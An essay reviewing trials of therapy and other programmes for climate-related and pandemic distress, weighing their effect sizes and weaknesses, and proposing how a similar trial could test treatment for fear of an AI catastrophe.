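Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024) describe the ClimateCope programme in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*. It has 15 modules, each with explanations, exercises and worksheets. Everyone began with an introduction and finished with a plan for keeping up what they had learned. For the six weeks in between, the team chose modules for each person based on questionnaires, a telephone interview and the person's own requests, so two participants could get quite different treatments.

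Each participant also had a therapist, who sent weekly feedback and answered other messages within 24 hours. The therapists were five psychology students who had finished their clinical training, and three licensed psychologists supervised them. Therapists and participants communicated only in writing during the treatment.

The material described participants' feelings as understandable, taught ways to handle them, and encouraged participants to act on their values. It never cast doubt on the reality or seriousness of climate change, so a participant who feared for her grandchildren didn't have to defend that fear before getting help with it.

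After eight weeks, the treated group was less depressed than the waiting-list group (d = 0.87), less stressed (d = 0.76) and less distressed about the climate (d = 0.79), and had a better quality of life (d = 0.79). The groups did not differ significantly in general anxiety, insomnia, alcohol use or climate-friendly behaviour.

The result for anxiety is disappointing, since many people want relief from fear most of all. But with 30 people in each group, this trial had only about a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.5. ClimateCope may still reduce anxiety by a worthwhile amount, or it may not reduce it at all.

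Lindhe and colleagues also conclude that the programme can relieve distress without making people do less for the climate. There was no sign of a large drop in climate action, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

### How big the benefit might be

An effect size of 0.87 means that the average treated person was less depressed than about 81% of the people on the waiting list, if the scores follow a bell curve. With so few participants, though, chance could have made the effect look much larger or smaller than it is. The size of the two groups gives a rough 95% interval:

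standard error ≈ √[(30 + 30) ÷ (30 × 30) + 0.87² ÷ (2 × 60)] ≈ 0.27

95% interval ≈ 0.87 ± (1.96 × 0.27) ≈ 0.3 to 1.4

At the bottom of that range, the average treated person would be less depressed than about 63% of the waiting-list group, a modest benefit. At the top, they would be less depressed than about 92% of that group, which would make ClimateCope one of the most effective psychological treatments. The calculation ignores dropouts and differences in starting scores, so the limits could be slightly different.

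The results as a whole are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The researchers compared the groups on eight outcomes and found significant differences on four. If the programme did nothing, they would expect fewer than one. However, the four outcomes overlap, because someone who becomes less depressed will usually also report less stress and a better life.

The interval doesn't account for the effect of the waiting list, which can make a treatment look better than it is. In 2014 Furukawa and colleagues pooled trials of therapy for depression and found that people on waiting lists appeared to do worse than people who got no treatment. Part of ClimateCope's apparent benefit may therefore come from the comparison group doing badly.

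Some of the benefit may also have come from the therapists' weekly attention. To find out whether the exercises themselves help, researchers would have to send the comparison group friendly weekly messages without any CBT. If the benefit for depression were half as large compared with that group, they would need about 85 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Participants rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had been through the programme. Someone who has worked hard for eight weeks with a pleasant therapist may report slightly more improvement than she has had. Researchers have to ask people how they feel, but they could also check things like days off work, or have each person assessed by an interviewer who doesn't know who got the treatment.

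The participants had also volunteered, mostly after seeing an advertisement on social media, and were willing to do reading and written exercises every week. The trial is a fair test for people like them, but it provides little evidence about people who are too depressed to open their email or who would never describe their trouble as climate distress.

### What nine participants said a year later

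A year after treatment, the researchers sent all 60 participants a questionnaire. Only 23 completed it, and nine of those agreed to a telephone interview. Five of the nine had started on the waiting list and had the treatment later.

Most participants still worried about the climate, but the worry affected them less. One woman said she no longer felt "doomsday panic". She still thought about the climate often during the day, but with "a sober concern" that no longer limited what she did. Another had decided that feeling worse didn't help the climate, so she might as well feel as good as possible. A third had learned to tell herself that a feeling wouldn't last forever, and then to let herself feel it.

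Participants' climate action changed in different directions. One replaced her heating system despite the expense. Another had long wanted to join the climate movement but lacked the energy and courage, and she joined after working out that it mattered to her. A third sold one of her companies and turned down some volunteer work to keep her commitments manageable. If some people do more and others do less, the average may hardly change, which is consistent with the absence of a significant difference in the trial.

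Participants also had complaints. Several found it hard to keep up with a new module every week. One compared the work to taking out monsters she had carefully hidden away and talking to them. The treatment coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and one participant felt that preventing a world war was more urgent than the climate. Some wanted to talk to a person instead of typing. One said she had needed a space to talk, and that a conversation with a psychologist would probably have helped more.

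Interviews like these can show how a treatment might work and what people disliked about it, but not how often it works. All nine interviewees were less distressed about the climate after treatment than before, so the interviews left out participants who hadn't improved. The interviewer had helped to write the programme and had been one of its therapists, which would have made it awkward to tell her that it hadn't helped. Lindhe and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

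The waiting-list group had also received the treatment by then, so the researchers had no untreated group for comparison. They can't tell whether the benefits measured at eight weeks outlasted the distress participants would have had without treatment.

### Two trials during the pandemic

The same research group, at Linköping University, had already tested this approach, internet CBT, against a waiting list in two trials with people whose mental health suffered during the pandemic. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aminoff, Sellén and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 52 adults enrolled in the summer of 2020. *Tailored internet-based psychological treatment for psychological problems during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Aminoff, Bobeck and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of 76 adults enrolled early in 2021, during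 a later wave.

The programme lasted seven weeks in 2020 and eight in 2021, and drew its modules from a set of 16 on subjects such as worry, sleep, stress and acceptance. The researchers adapted the exercises to pandemic restrictions. For someone with social anxiety, the example exercise was to telephone someone, whereas before the pandemic a therapist might have encouraged a visit to a shopping centre. Therapists spent about 16 minutes a week on each participant.

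The table gives the effect sizes for outcomes on which the groups differed significantly.

| Outcome | ClimateCope (60 people) | Pandemic, 2020 (52 people) | Pandemic, 2021 (76 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Stress | 0.76 | 1.04 | No significant difference |
| Anxiety | No significant difference | 0.82 | No significant difference |
| Quality of life | 0.79 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
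| Insomnia | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.48 |

Depression is the only outcome that clearly improved in all three trials. One reason may be that participants in the pandemic trials mostly completed the modules that therapists use for depression. In the 2021 trial, 21 of the 37 people in the treatment group finished the module on negative thoughts, and 18 finished the one on behavioural activation (planning rewarding or useful activities). Only five finished the module on anxiety, though 14 finished a separate one on worry. When each person gets a different treatment, an exercise that helps a few people with panic or sleep will hardly affect the group's average.

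It is still unclear whether treatment reduces anxiety. In a 2021 trial, the treated group finished 1.4 points less anxious than the waiting-list group on a 21-point scale, after adjusting for starting scores. The 95% interval ran from 3.3 points less anxious to 0.5 points more anxious. The researchers had hoped to recruit 160 people and calculated that they needed 120, but recruitment fell short, so the trial was much less able to detect an effect than they had planned.

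Many people on the waiting lists also got better. The researchers counted how many participants became less depressed by more than measurement error could explain. In the 2021 trial, 20 of the 37 treated people improved that much, but so did 15 of the 39 people on the waiting list. By that count, the treatment helped roughly one extra person for every six treated. In the 2020 trial, the figures were 13 of 26 and 8 of 26, or about one extra person in five. However, the treated group in 2020 started out more depressed, so they had more room to improve.

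In 2020, five of the 26 participants waiting for treatment became clearly more anxious, while none of the treated participants did. Treatment may have protected people from getting worse as well as helping them recover, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

In both trials, participants completed only about four modules on average. In the 2021 trial, those who completed more didn't improve more. Aminoff and colleagues suggest that a small amount of therapy may be enough if it deals with a person's main problem. Another possibility is that much of the benefit came from having a therapist write to them every week, which happened for all participants whether or not they did the exercises.

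The 2021 trial followed participants up after a year. The treated group's average depression score had fallen further, from 17.2 to 10.5 on a 63-point scale, and anxiety had fallen too. But by then the waiting-list group had also had the treatment, so there was no untreated group for comparison, and Sweden had lifted most of its pandemic restrictions. People who were distressed because they couldn't see their friends would probably have felt better once they could, even without treatment.

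Both trials excluded people at high risk of suicide and people too ill to take part. The results therefore don't show whether a few messages a week would be enough for someone in a crisis.

One research group ran all three Swedish trials in the table, using similar materials, so the mixed results of trials elsewhere matter. Aminoff and colleagues cite a three-week online programme that reduced worry about the pandemic without a therapist's help, and a trial of internet CBT that had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

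### A nature programme that raised anxiety

Trials with young people have been less encouraging. In *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention*, Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) worked with 86 girls aged 15 and 16 at a secondary school in Thurles, Ireland. Half had their usual lessons. The others received weekly online messages about the climate for four weeks, which the researchers wrote with generative AI, then went on a half-day trip to the River Shannon. There they had a climate lesson, helped restore the river, planted trees and tried forest bathing (spending time quietly among trees).

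The programme was meant to build "climate capability", which covers understanding climate change, being motivated to act and seeing the need for collective action. Capability scores rose by 8.2 points more in the programme group than in the comparison group.

Eco-anxiety also rose in the programme group, from an average of 7.7 to 13.4 on a scale that runs to 39, while it fell slightly in the comparison group. The difference in change between the groups was 7.2 points (95% interval 3.7 to 10.7), or about 0.9 standard deviations of the girls' change scores. The programme therefore increased eco-anxiety about as much as ClimateCope reduced depression.

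Glynn and colleagues think the extra anxiety may be useful, because anxious people are often more willing to act. In interviews, girls from the programme group spoke of hope and of doing their part. Scores on the part of the scale that covers problems such as poor sleep didn't rise significantly more than in the comparison group. But the researchers didn't measure whether the girls did more for the environment, and they took their last measurements at the end of the programme. The anxiety could have faded afterwards, led to action or persisted.

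The girls hadn't sought help for distress, and most had little eco-anxiety to begin with, so the trial is better evidence about teaching than about treatment. It also tested the climate messages and the trip together, so it can't show whether the messages frightened the girls while the trip among trees calmed them. If the trial had measured only capability, the programme would have looked like a complete success.

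### Art and philosophy in four classrooms

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention*, Léger-Goodes, Herba and colleagues (2026) tested a program of art and philosophical discussion with 87 children aged 9 to 12 at a school in Quebec. Two classes had seven weekly sessions, each with about half an hour of art and 20 minutes of discussion, and two other classes formed a waitlist comparison group. In one session, the children drew the planet as it might look in 50 years and talked about hope and despair. In another, they painted a rock with something in nature they wanted to look after.

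The researchers hoped the sessions would encourage meaning-focused coping, such as having faith that people can solve the problem together. Meaning-focused coping didn't change in the classes that made art or in the classes that waited. On a scale from 0 to 3, eco-anxiety fell from 0.73 to 0.57 in the art classes and almost as much, from 0.66 to 0.52, in the waiting classes.

Without the waiting classes, the researchers might have credited the art with the improvement. The CBT Lab had no control group, so its results carry the same risk. In Quebec, the weather may have been partly responsible. The children first answered the questions in February 2024, during a record warm spell that melted the snow. Nights at that time of year are usually around −25°C. The researchers suspect that everyone was talking about climate change that month and had moved on by April.

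The trial doesn't prove that such sessions are useless, because the children were hardly anxious to start with and had little room to improve, much like the participants in "Sustainable Choices". All four classes were in one school, and children who had the sessions may have told friends in the other classes about them. With only two classes in each group, one calm teacher or one worried child who talked a lot could also have shifted the results. The children who discussed climate change didn't become more anxious than those who didn't, which is reassuring for teachers who worry about raising the subject.

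### An app that responds to bad moments

Researchers in Germany are testing CliMACT (Climate Mind and Act), a programme for young people who are already distressed. It combines three sessions with a mental-health professional and six weeks of exercises on a phone. The exercises come from acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) and from therapy that teaches self-compassion. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a first trial with 50 people aged 14 to 25.

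Several times a day, the app asks users how they feel. In the version for the larger trial, if someone's answer is clearly worse than their recent average, the app immediately offers a compassion exercise. A student who reads about a flood while riding the bus to school might get a prompt before she arrives, instead of having to remember the feeling for next week's appointment.

The first trial was mainly designed to test whether researchers could recruit people, keep them in the study and deliver the programme properly. They finished collecting data in August 2025 and expected to publish in 2026. A trial of that size can show that participants hate the app or stop using it, but it can't reliably estimate how much the app helps.

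A larger trial has already begun. According to its entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *Efficacy of CliMACT, a digital training for mental health promotion in youth* (2025), the earlier work showed that the programme was feasible. The researchers aim to enrol 160 people by the end of December 2026, follow them for three months after the training and finish in May 2027. With 80 people in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45. The entry's main hypothesis is that the trained group will have more climate distress, which is presumably a mistake.

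Both trials compare CliMACT with the ordinary services that anyone can use. This avoids some of the problems of using a waiting list, but many people in the comparison group may use no services at all. The comparison group also will not have the three conversations with a professional that the CliMACT group receives, so if the CliMACT group does better, the researchers will still have to work out whether the app or the conversations helped.

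### What the reviews conclude

Evidence was already scarce in 2021, when Baudon and Jachens found only two evaluations. According to Lindhe and colleagues, a 2022 review of climate anxiety treatments by Bingley and colleagues found some support in interviews and similar material but a lack of quantitative evidence. Bingley and colleagues also urged researchers to check whether treatments harmed society or the environment, for example by making people calmer and less willing to act. The ClimateCope trial, published in 2023, was an attempt to provide quantitative evidence, and it measured climate action partly to check for such harm.

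Broader reviews can make it seem that much more is known because they include studies of disaster survivors. *Mental health and psychosocial interventions in the context of climate change*, a 2024 scoping review, covers 16 academic studies, seven of which reported results on effectiveness. But it includes wildfires, droughts and cyclones as well as climate change in general. In one study, therapists in Nigeria gave 20 sessions of a treatment related to CBT to 49 flood victims with clinical depression. Recovering from a flood is a different problem from distress about a possible future one, even if some of the same exercises help with both.

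The largest review, *Climate-Related and Nature-Based Interventions for Mental Health* (Brandt, De Prisco and colleagues, 2026), is an umbrella review, which pools the results of existing meta-analyses. It draws on 28 meta-analyses covering 344 studies, and rates how far readers should trust each of 91 links between a type of treatment and an outcome. Ten links were rated moderate, and the other 81 low or very low. Psychological and social treatments for the effects of climate hazards were rated very low because there was so little data.

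The better evidence was for spending time in nature. Nature-based programmes reduced tension by 0.87 standard deviations and unpleasant feelings by 0.51, and improved wellbeing by 0.40. The evidence for these effects was moderately credible. However, the programmes didn't address climate change. The results give a worried person a decent reason to spend time in nature, but they don't show that it will change how she feels about the future. Brandt and colleagues conclude that, for now, people who plan mental-health care for climate change have to rely largely on research from other settings.

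An umbrella review can also be slow to reflect new trials, because it counts a trial only once a meta-analysis has included it. Brandt and colleagues stopped searching in November 2024, before the Irish and Quebec trials came out. Those trials would probably not have made the overall findings more favourable, since eco-anxiety rose in one and the programme made no difference in the other.

### Fear of nuclear war

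Fear of nuclear war is a precedent for distress about AI risk, because people lived for decades with the threat of a sudden catastrophe whose probability nobody knew. The best-known studies from the 1980s are surveys. In 1984, for example, Solantaus and colleagues reported that Finnish 12- to 18-year-olds named war more often than anything else when asked about their fears. These surveys showed that the fear was common, at least when researchers asked about it, but they didn't test any treatment.

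Poikolainen and colleagues reported in 2004 that Finnish adolescents who often feared nuclear war were more likely to have a common mental disorder, such as depression or anxiety, five years later. The fear may have contributed to the illness or been an early sign of it in people who worried about many things. Only a trial that relieved the fear in some of the adolescents could have shown which explanation was right.

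Joanna Macy, an American activist and Buddhist teacher, ran workshops where people spoke openly about their despair over nuclear weapons and then turned to what they could do. She published a guide to running them in 1983. The workshops resemble today's climate groups, and participants' praise for either has the same weakness as evidence.

Old journals or dissertations may contain controlled trials of treatment for nuclear fear, but any such trials have had little visible influence on later work, since Lindhe and colleagues describe ClimateCope as the first programme of its kind. Researchers who treated people for nuclear fear in 1986 and questioned them again in 1991 would have needed an untreated group to tell how much of any relief was due to the therapy, because the Cold War had all but ended by then.

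## What counts as helping, and whether climate findings apply to AI fears

Suppose a dental nurse who fears AI finishes a course of therapy and says it helped. She could mean that her symptoms have eased, so she has fewer panic attacks and falls asleep by midnight. She could also mean that she functions better and gets to work on time, or that her quality of life has improved because she enjoys her garden again. She might mean that her beliefs about AI are more accurate, or that she is doing useful work and keeping it up, such as campaigning for safety tests or looking after patients.

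These outcomes often improve together. In *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, Wahlund, Spångberg and colleagues (2025) gave 55 Swedish adults a five-week course on worry and kept 27 on a waiting list. On a 21-point scale, anxiety fell from 13.0 to 7.1 in the course group and from 13.2 to 11.4 in the waiting-list group. Daily functioning also improved (d = 0.58), and the drop in worry seemed to account for about two-thirds of that gain. But the researchers tracked worry and functioning over the same five weeks, so some people may have worried less because they were coping better at work.

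### Three people who got better, or didn't

A web designer puts the chance of extinction from AI at 40% and can't sleep. Then he decides the idea is science fiction, and within a week he is sleeping well, finishing projects and enjoying his weekends. Whether his beliefs are more accurate depends on why he changed his mind. He may have found a mistake in his reasoning, or he may have stopped reading anyone who disagreed with him. He would get the same score on a symptom questionnaire either way. He has also cancelled his donation to a safety group, which is a loss if he was right the first time.

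A piano teacher expects a catastrophe and feels sad whenever a pupil talks about growing up. She also teaches well, sings in a choir, sees her friends and likes her life. Her sadness would raise her score on a depression questionnaire, so she might count as a treatment failure in a trial that measured only symptoms.

A short trial can miss problems that appear later. Suppose an activist joins a campaign in January, and by March she is half as anxious because she has company and something to do. She keeps taking on more, and by November she can't face opening her email and leaves the movement. In a trial that ended in March, she would be among the best results. The comparison between treated and untreated people in ClimateCope lasted only eight weeks.

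### Who puts which outcome first

Therapists usually start with symptoms and functioning, because patients want help with those. They can also work on both without deciding who is right about AI. Researchers have concentrated on symptoms. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of transdiagnostic cognitive behavioural therapies*, Schaeuffele, Meine and colleagues (2024) call for more study of functioning and quality of life.

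Ruby puts accurate beliefs first, because people who lose sight of a danger won't try to prevent it. A sceptic such as Hamiel might also care most about accuracy, but would expect accurate beliefs to make people calmer. Hamiel would therefore probably welcome the web designer's change of mind, which would worry Ruby.

Campaigners tend to put useful work ahead of staying calm, because they see little use in calm if people are about to die. Sarah, who defends living in the Slow World, puts more weight on quality of life, because friendships and lazy Sundays are worth having even if the worst forecasts are right.

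These priorities conflict less in practice than they seem to. Someone who sleeps four hours a night will probably reason and campaign badly. One ClimateCope participant told Lindhe and colleagues that she had to put on her own oxygen mask before she could help anyone else. The conflict is sharpest when people feel better because they have changed their beliefs or stopped doing the work.

### The argument from climate distress

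Without any trials on AI risk distress, the case for treating it with methods from climate research rests on an argument like this:

1. Climate change and AI both threaten a future harm to everyone, and one person can barely affect either.
2. Treatments for climate distress change how people respond to their fear, not what they believe about the threat.
3. The same treatments should therefore work for fear of AI.

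Comparing AI risk to climate change is fair for most people. A librarian can't stop a company from training a new model, just as she can't close a coal plant. The comparison is less fair for an engineer who is frightened of the model she is building. She can object or resign, and therapy that only taught her to live with the fear might keep her from doing either.

The timelines also differ. People distressed about the climate often imagine things getting worse over decades, while someone distressed about AI may expect to die within five years. Alex, the engineer in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, wondered whether to bother exercising, and he might wonder the same about eight weeks of worksheets. But eight weeks is about 3% of five years, and if the treatment worked, he would sleep better for the rest of that time.

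People who have had cancer also live with a real threat that could kill them within a few years. Tauber, O'Toole and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence*, combined 23 controlled trials with 2,965 patients and survivors. Treatment reduced the fear by 0.33 standard deviations, and most of that benefit remained about seven months later (0.28). Newer forms of CBT that work on how people worry had a larger effect (0.42) than traditional CBT (0.24), which focuses on identifying distorted thoughts. Those two figures come from different trials, so something other than the type of CBT may explain the gap, but they suggest that therapists can reduce a realistic fear without disputing it.

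Online treatment may work for this fear too. *Web-based interventions for fear of cancer recurrence* (2024) reports a benefit in 11 of 15 randomised trials, though how long it lasted varied. However, most people in the trials that Tauber and colleagues reviewed had no sign of remaining disease, and their doctors could tell them something about their chances, which nobody can do for someone afraid of AI.

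People afraid of AI also have fewer small things they can do about the threat than people afraid of climate change. A ClimateCope participant who replaced her heating system said it felt really good to act on her feelings, but deleting a chatbot does almost nothing to prevent extinction. However, the people treated in ClimateCope became less depressed without a significant rise in climate action, so the benefit may not have depended on taking action. The actions people take as part of therapy also don't have to address the threat. For example, a father can act on his values by taking his son fishing.

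### When the therapist can't confirm the threat

Climate treatments don't leave beliefs entirely unchanged. After ClimateCope, one participant began watching for good news, such as a new law. Someone who did the same with AI news might lower their P(doom).

Climate therapists can also tell clients that scientists agree with them. In an advice column for Grist, an environmental magazine, a therapist recalls helping clients spot distorted thinking, then realising that the anxiety of climate-aware clients "isn't distorted at all". A therapist can't say the same to someone who is 90% sure that AI will cause human extinction, because experts disagree so much about the risk.

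Even without endorsing a client's belief about AI, a therapist can say that the fear makes sense given that belief. The best evidence that this could be enough comes from an extreme case, in which therapists didn't share their patients' beliefs at all. In *Effects of cognitive behaviour therapy for worry on persecutory delusions*, Freeman, Dunn and colleagues (2015) studied 150 people with psychosis who believed that others meant to harm them. Fear of AI is not a delusion, but the trial shows what therapists can do when they can't endorse a belief.

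Half of the patients had six sessions on worry as well as their usual care. The therapists did not challenge the delusions. They taught patients to limit their worrying to about 20 minutes a day and to plan activities for when they worried most. After eight weeks, worry had fallen by 6.35 points more than in the comparison group, on a scale from 16 to 80. The delusions had also eased, and both improvements lasted until the final check at 24 weeks. The comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra attention from therapists.

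If therapy for worry also lowered a client's P(doom), it would be hard to tell whether the client had become more accurate or just less afraid. Freeman's trial doesn't show how likely such a drop is, because its delusion scale covers preoccupation and distress as well as conviction. The patients may have held their beliefs just as strongly but thought about them less.

People who fear AI may also meet more disbelief than people who fear climate change. A relative who would sympathise with a fear of floods might laugh at a fear of superintelligence. Disbelief could make someone reluctant to see a therapist, or especially glad to find one who listens. The patients in Freeman's trial had probably often been disbelieved, yet 60 of the 73 offered therapy attended at least six sessions.

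### Treatments that work across different worries

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a treatment for one fear also works for another. Wahlund and colleagues have tested this fairly directly. In 2020 they tried a three-week course for worry about Covid with 670 people, and it reduced worry more than a waiting list did (d = 0.74). They then rewrote the course for worries of any kind and extended it to five weeks. In a trial of 82 people, the effect was similar or larger (d = 0.96).

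The newer course would be easy to adapt to AI. Participants keep a diary of their worries and mark each one as helpful or unhelpful. They use ordinary problem-solving on worries they can act on, such as whether to keep paying into a pension. They cut down or postpone checking, then practise stepping back from worries they can't solve, such as whether AI will kill everyone. The last module helps them turn to activities they care about. People without a therapist improved about as much as those with one, although each group had fewer than 30 people.

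Some participants reported more worry during the course, but the increase was mild and temporary. Participants had struggled with worry for about 19 years on average, and most were women. The course might work differently for someone who was rarely anxious until a recent event, such as an AI researcher's resignation.

A single treatment can also help people with different disorders. Schaeuffele and colleagues pooled 53 trials, with 6,705 participants, of CBT packages designed for several kinds of anxiety and depression at once. The packages did about as well as CBT designed for one disorder. The packages reduced anxiety by 1.24 standard deviations compared with waiting lists and by 0.14 compared with other active treatments, though the 0.14 difference could be due to chance.

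The evidence for online CBT for stress also depends heavily on comparisons with waiting lists. *Internet-delivered cognitive behavioral interventions to reduce elevated stress* (Svärdman, Sjöwall and Lindsäter, 2022) found an effect of d = 0.78, but 10 of its 13 studies used a waiting list as the comparison. Early trials can also exaggerate a treatment's benefit. *A randomised controlled trial of a worry intervention* (2010), the pilot for Freeman's study, found that therapy reduced worry by 10 points, compared with 6.35 in the full trial. A programme like ClimateCope would therefore probably help some people who fear AI, but by less than the original trial suggests.

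### A trial that would test it

To test this directly, researchers could run a trial with adults whose fear of an AI catastrophe has lasted at least a month and disrupts their sleep, work or relationships. They should advertise through both family doctors and LessWrong, so that the trial includes people who don't work on AI as well as alignment researchers. Anyone at high risk of suicide would need immediate care instead.

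Half of the participants, chosen at random, would get a version of ClimateCope adapted to AI. The others would exchange supportive messages with a therapist, who would spend the same amount of time on each person. The second group's results would show how much people improve without the programme. In *Severe COVID anxiety among adults in the United Kingdom*, average Covid anxiety scores fell from 12.4 to 6.8 within six months among the 204 people who completed the follow-up. Fear of AI could fade similarly after a frightening week of news.

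The trial would measure all five outcomes:

| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Symptoms | Standard anxiety and depression scales, plus a separate scale for distress about AI |
| Functioning | The Work and Social Adjustment Scale, which asks how far a problem interferes with work, home and social life |
| Quality of life | A standard questionnaire about satisfaction with life |
| Accurate beliefs | Knowledge of what expert surveys found, and scored forecasts of AI events due within a year |
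| Sustained useful work | Whether people keep up the work they said mattered to them, plus a burnout scale |

Distress about AI needs its own scale because distress about a particular subject overlaps only partly with general symptoms. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the relationship of eco-emotions* (Rana, Morris and colleagues, 2026) found correlations of only 0.29 to 0.34 between young adults' eco-anxiety and their depression, stress and general anxiety.

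The widely used Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale wouldn't be suitable. According to *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* (2026), it covers learning to use AI, losing work to it, not understanding it and finding it frightening. One item quoted in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (2026) is about whether people find humanoid AI scary. The scale for existential anxiety about AI used in the survey by Alkhalifah and colleagues might be a better starting point, but researchers would need to check that it separates fear of extinction from fear of losing one's purpose.

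Researchers should also record each person's P(doom) for a fixed event and date, but they shouldn't count a fall as success. Functioning would be the best main outcome, because therapists, campaigners and sceptics all want people to be able to sleep, work and look after their children. The researchers would have to commit to it in advance, so that they couldn't pick whichever of the five outcomes looked best.

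The number of people they need depends on the size of effect they want to detect. For d = 0.5, with an 80% chance of detecting it and the usual 5% limit on false positives:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 63

A more exact calculation gives 64 people per group, or 128 in total. In the trials that Schaeuffele and colleagues reviewed, about 20% of people in online treatment gave no data at the end, so the researchers should enrol 160. An effect of 0.5 may be optimistic when the comparison group also has a kind therapist. If the true effect were 0.33, as in the cancer trials, they would need about 145 people per group, and if it were 0.14, about 800 per group.

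Researchers would measure outcomes after eight weeks, six months and a year, which is long enough to detect whether activists who felt better at first later burned out. They would offer the comparison group the programme after the year ended, but anyone who got much worse would get treatment at once. Both groups should enrol during the same weeks, so that an alarming announcement affects them equally.

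If both groups improved by the same amount, the trial alone couldn't show whether the supportive messages had helped or whether people had recovered with time. To find out, the researchers would need a third group that received neither the programme nor the messages.
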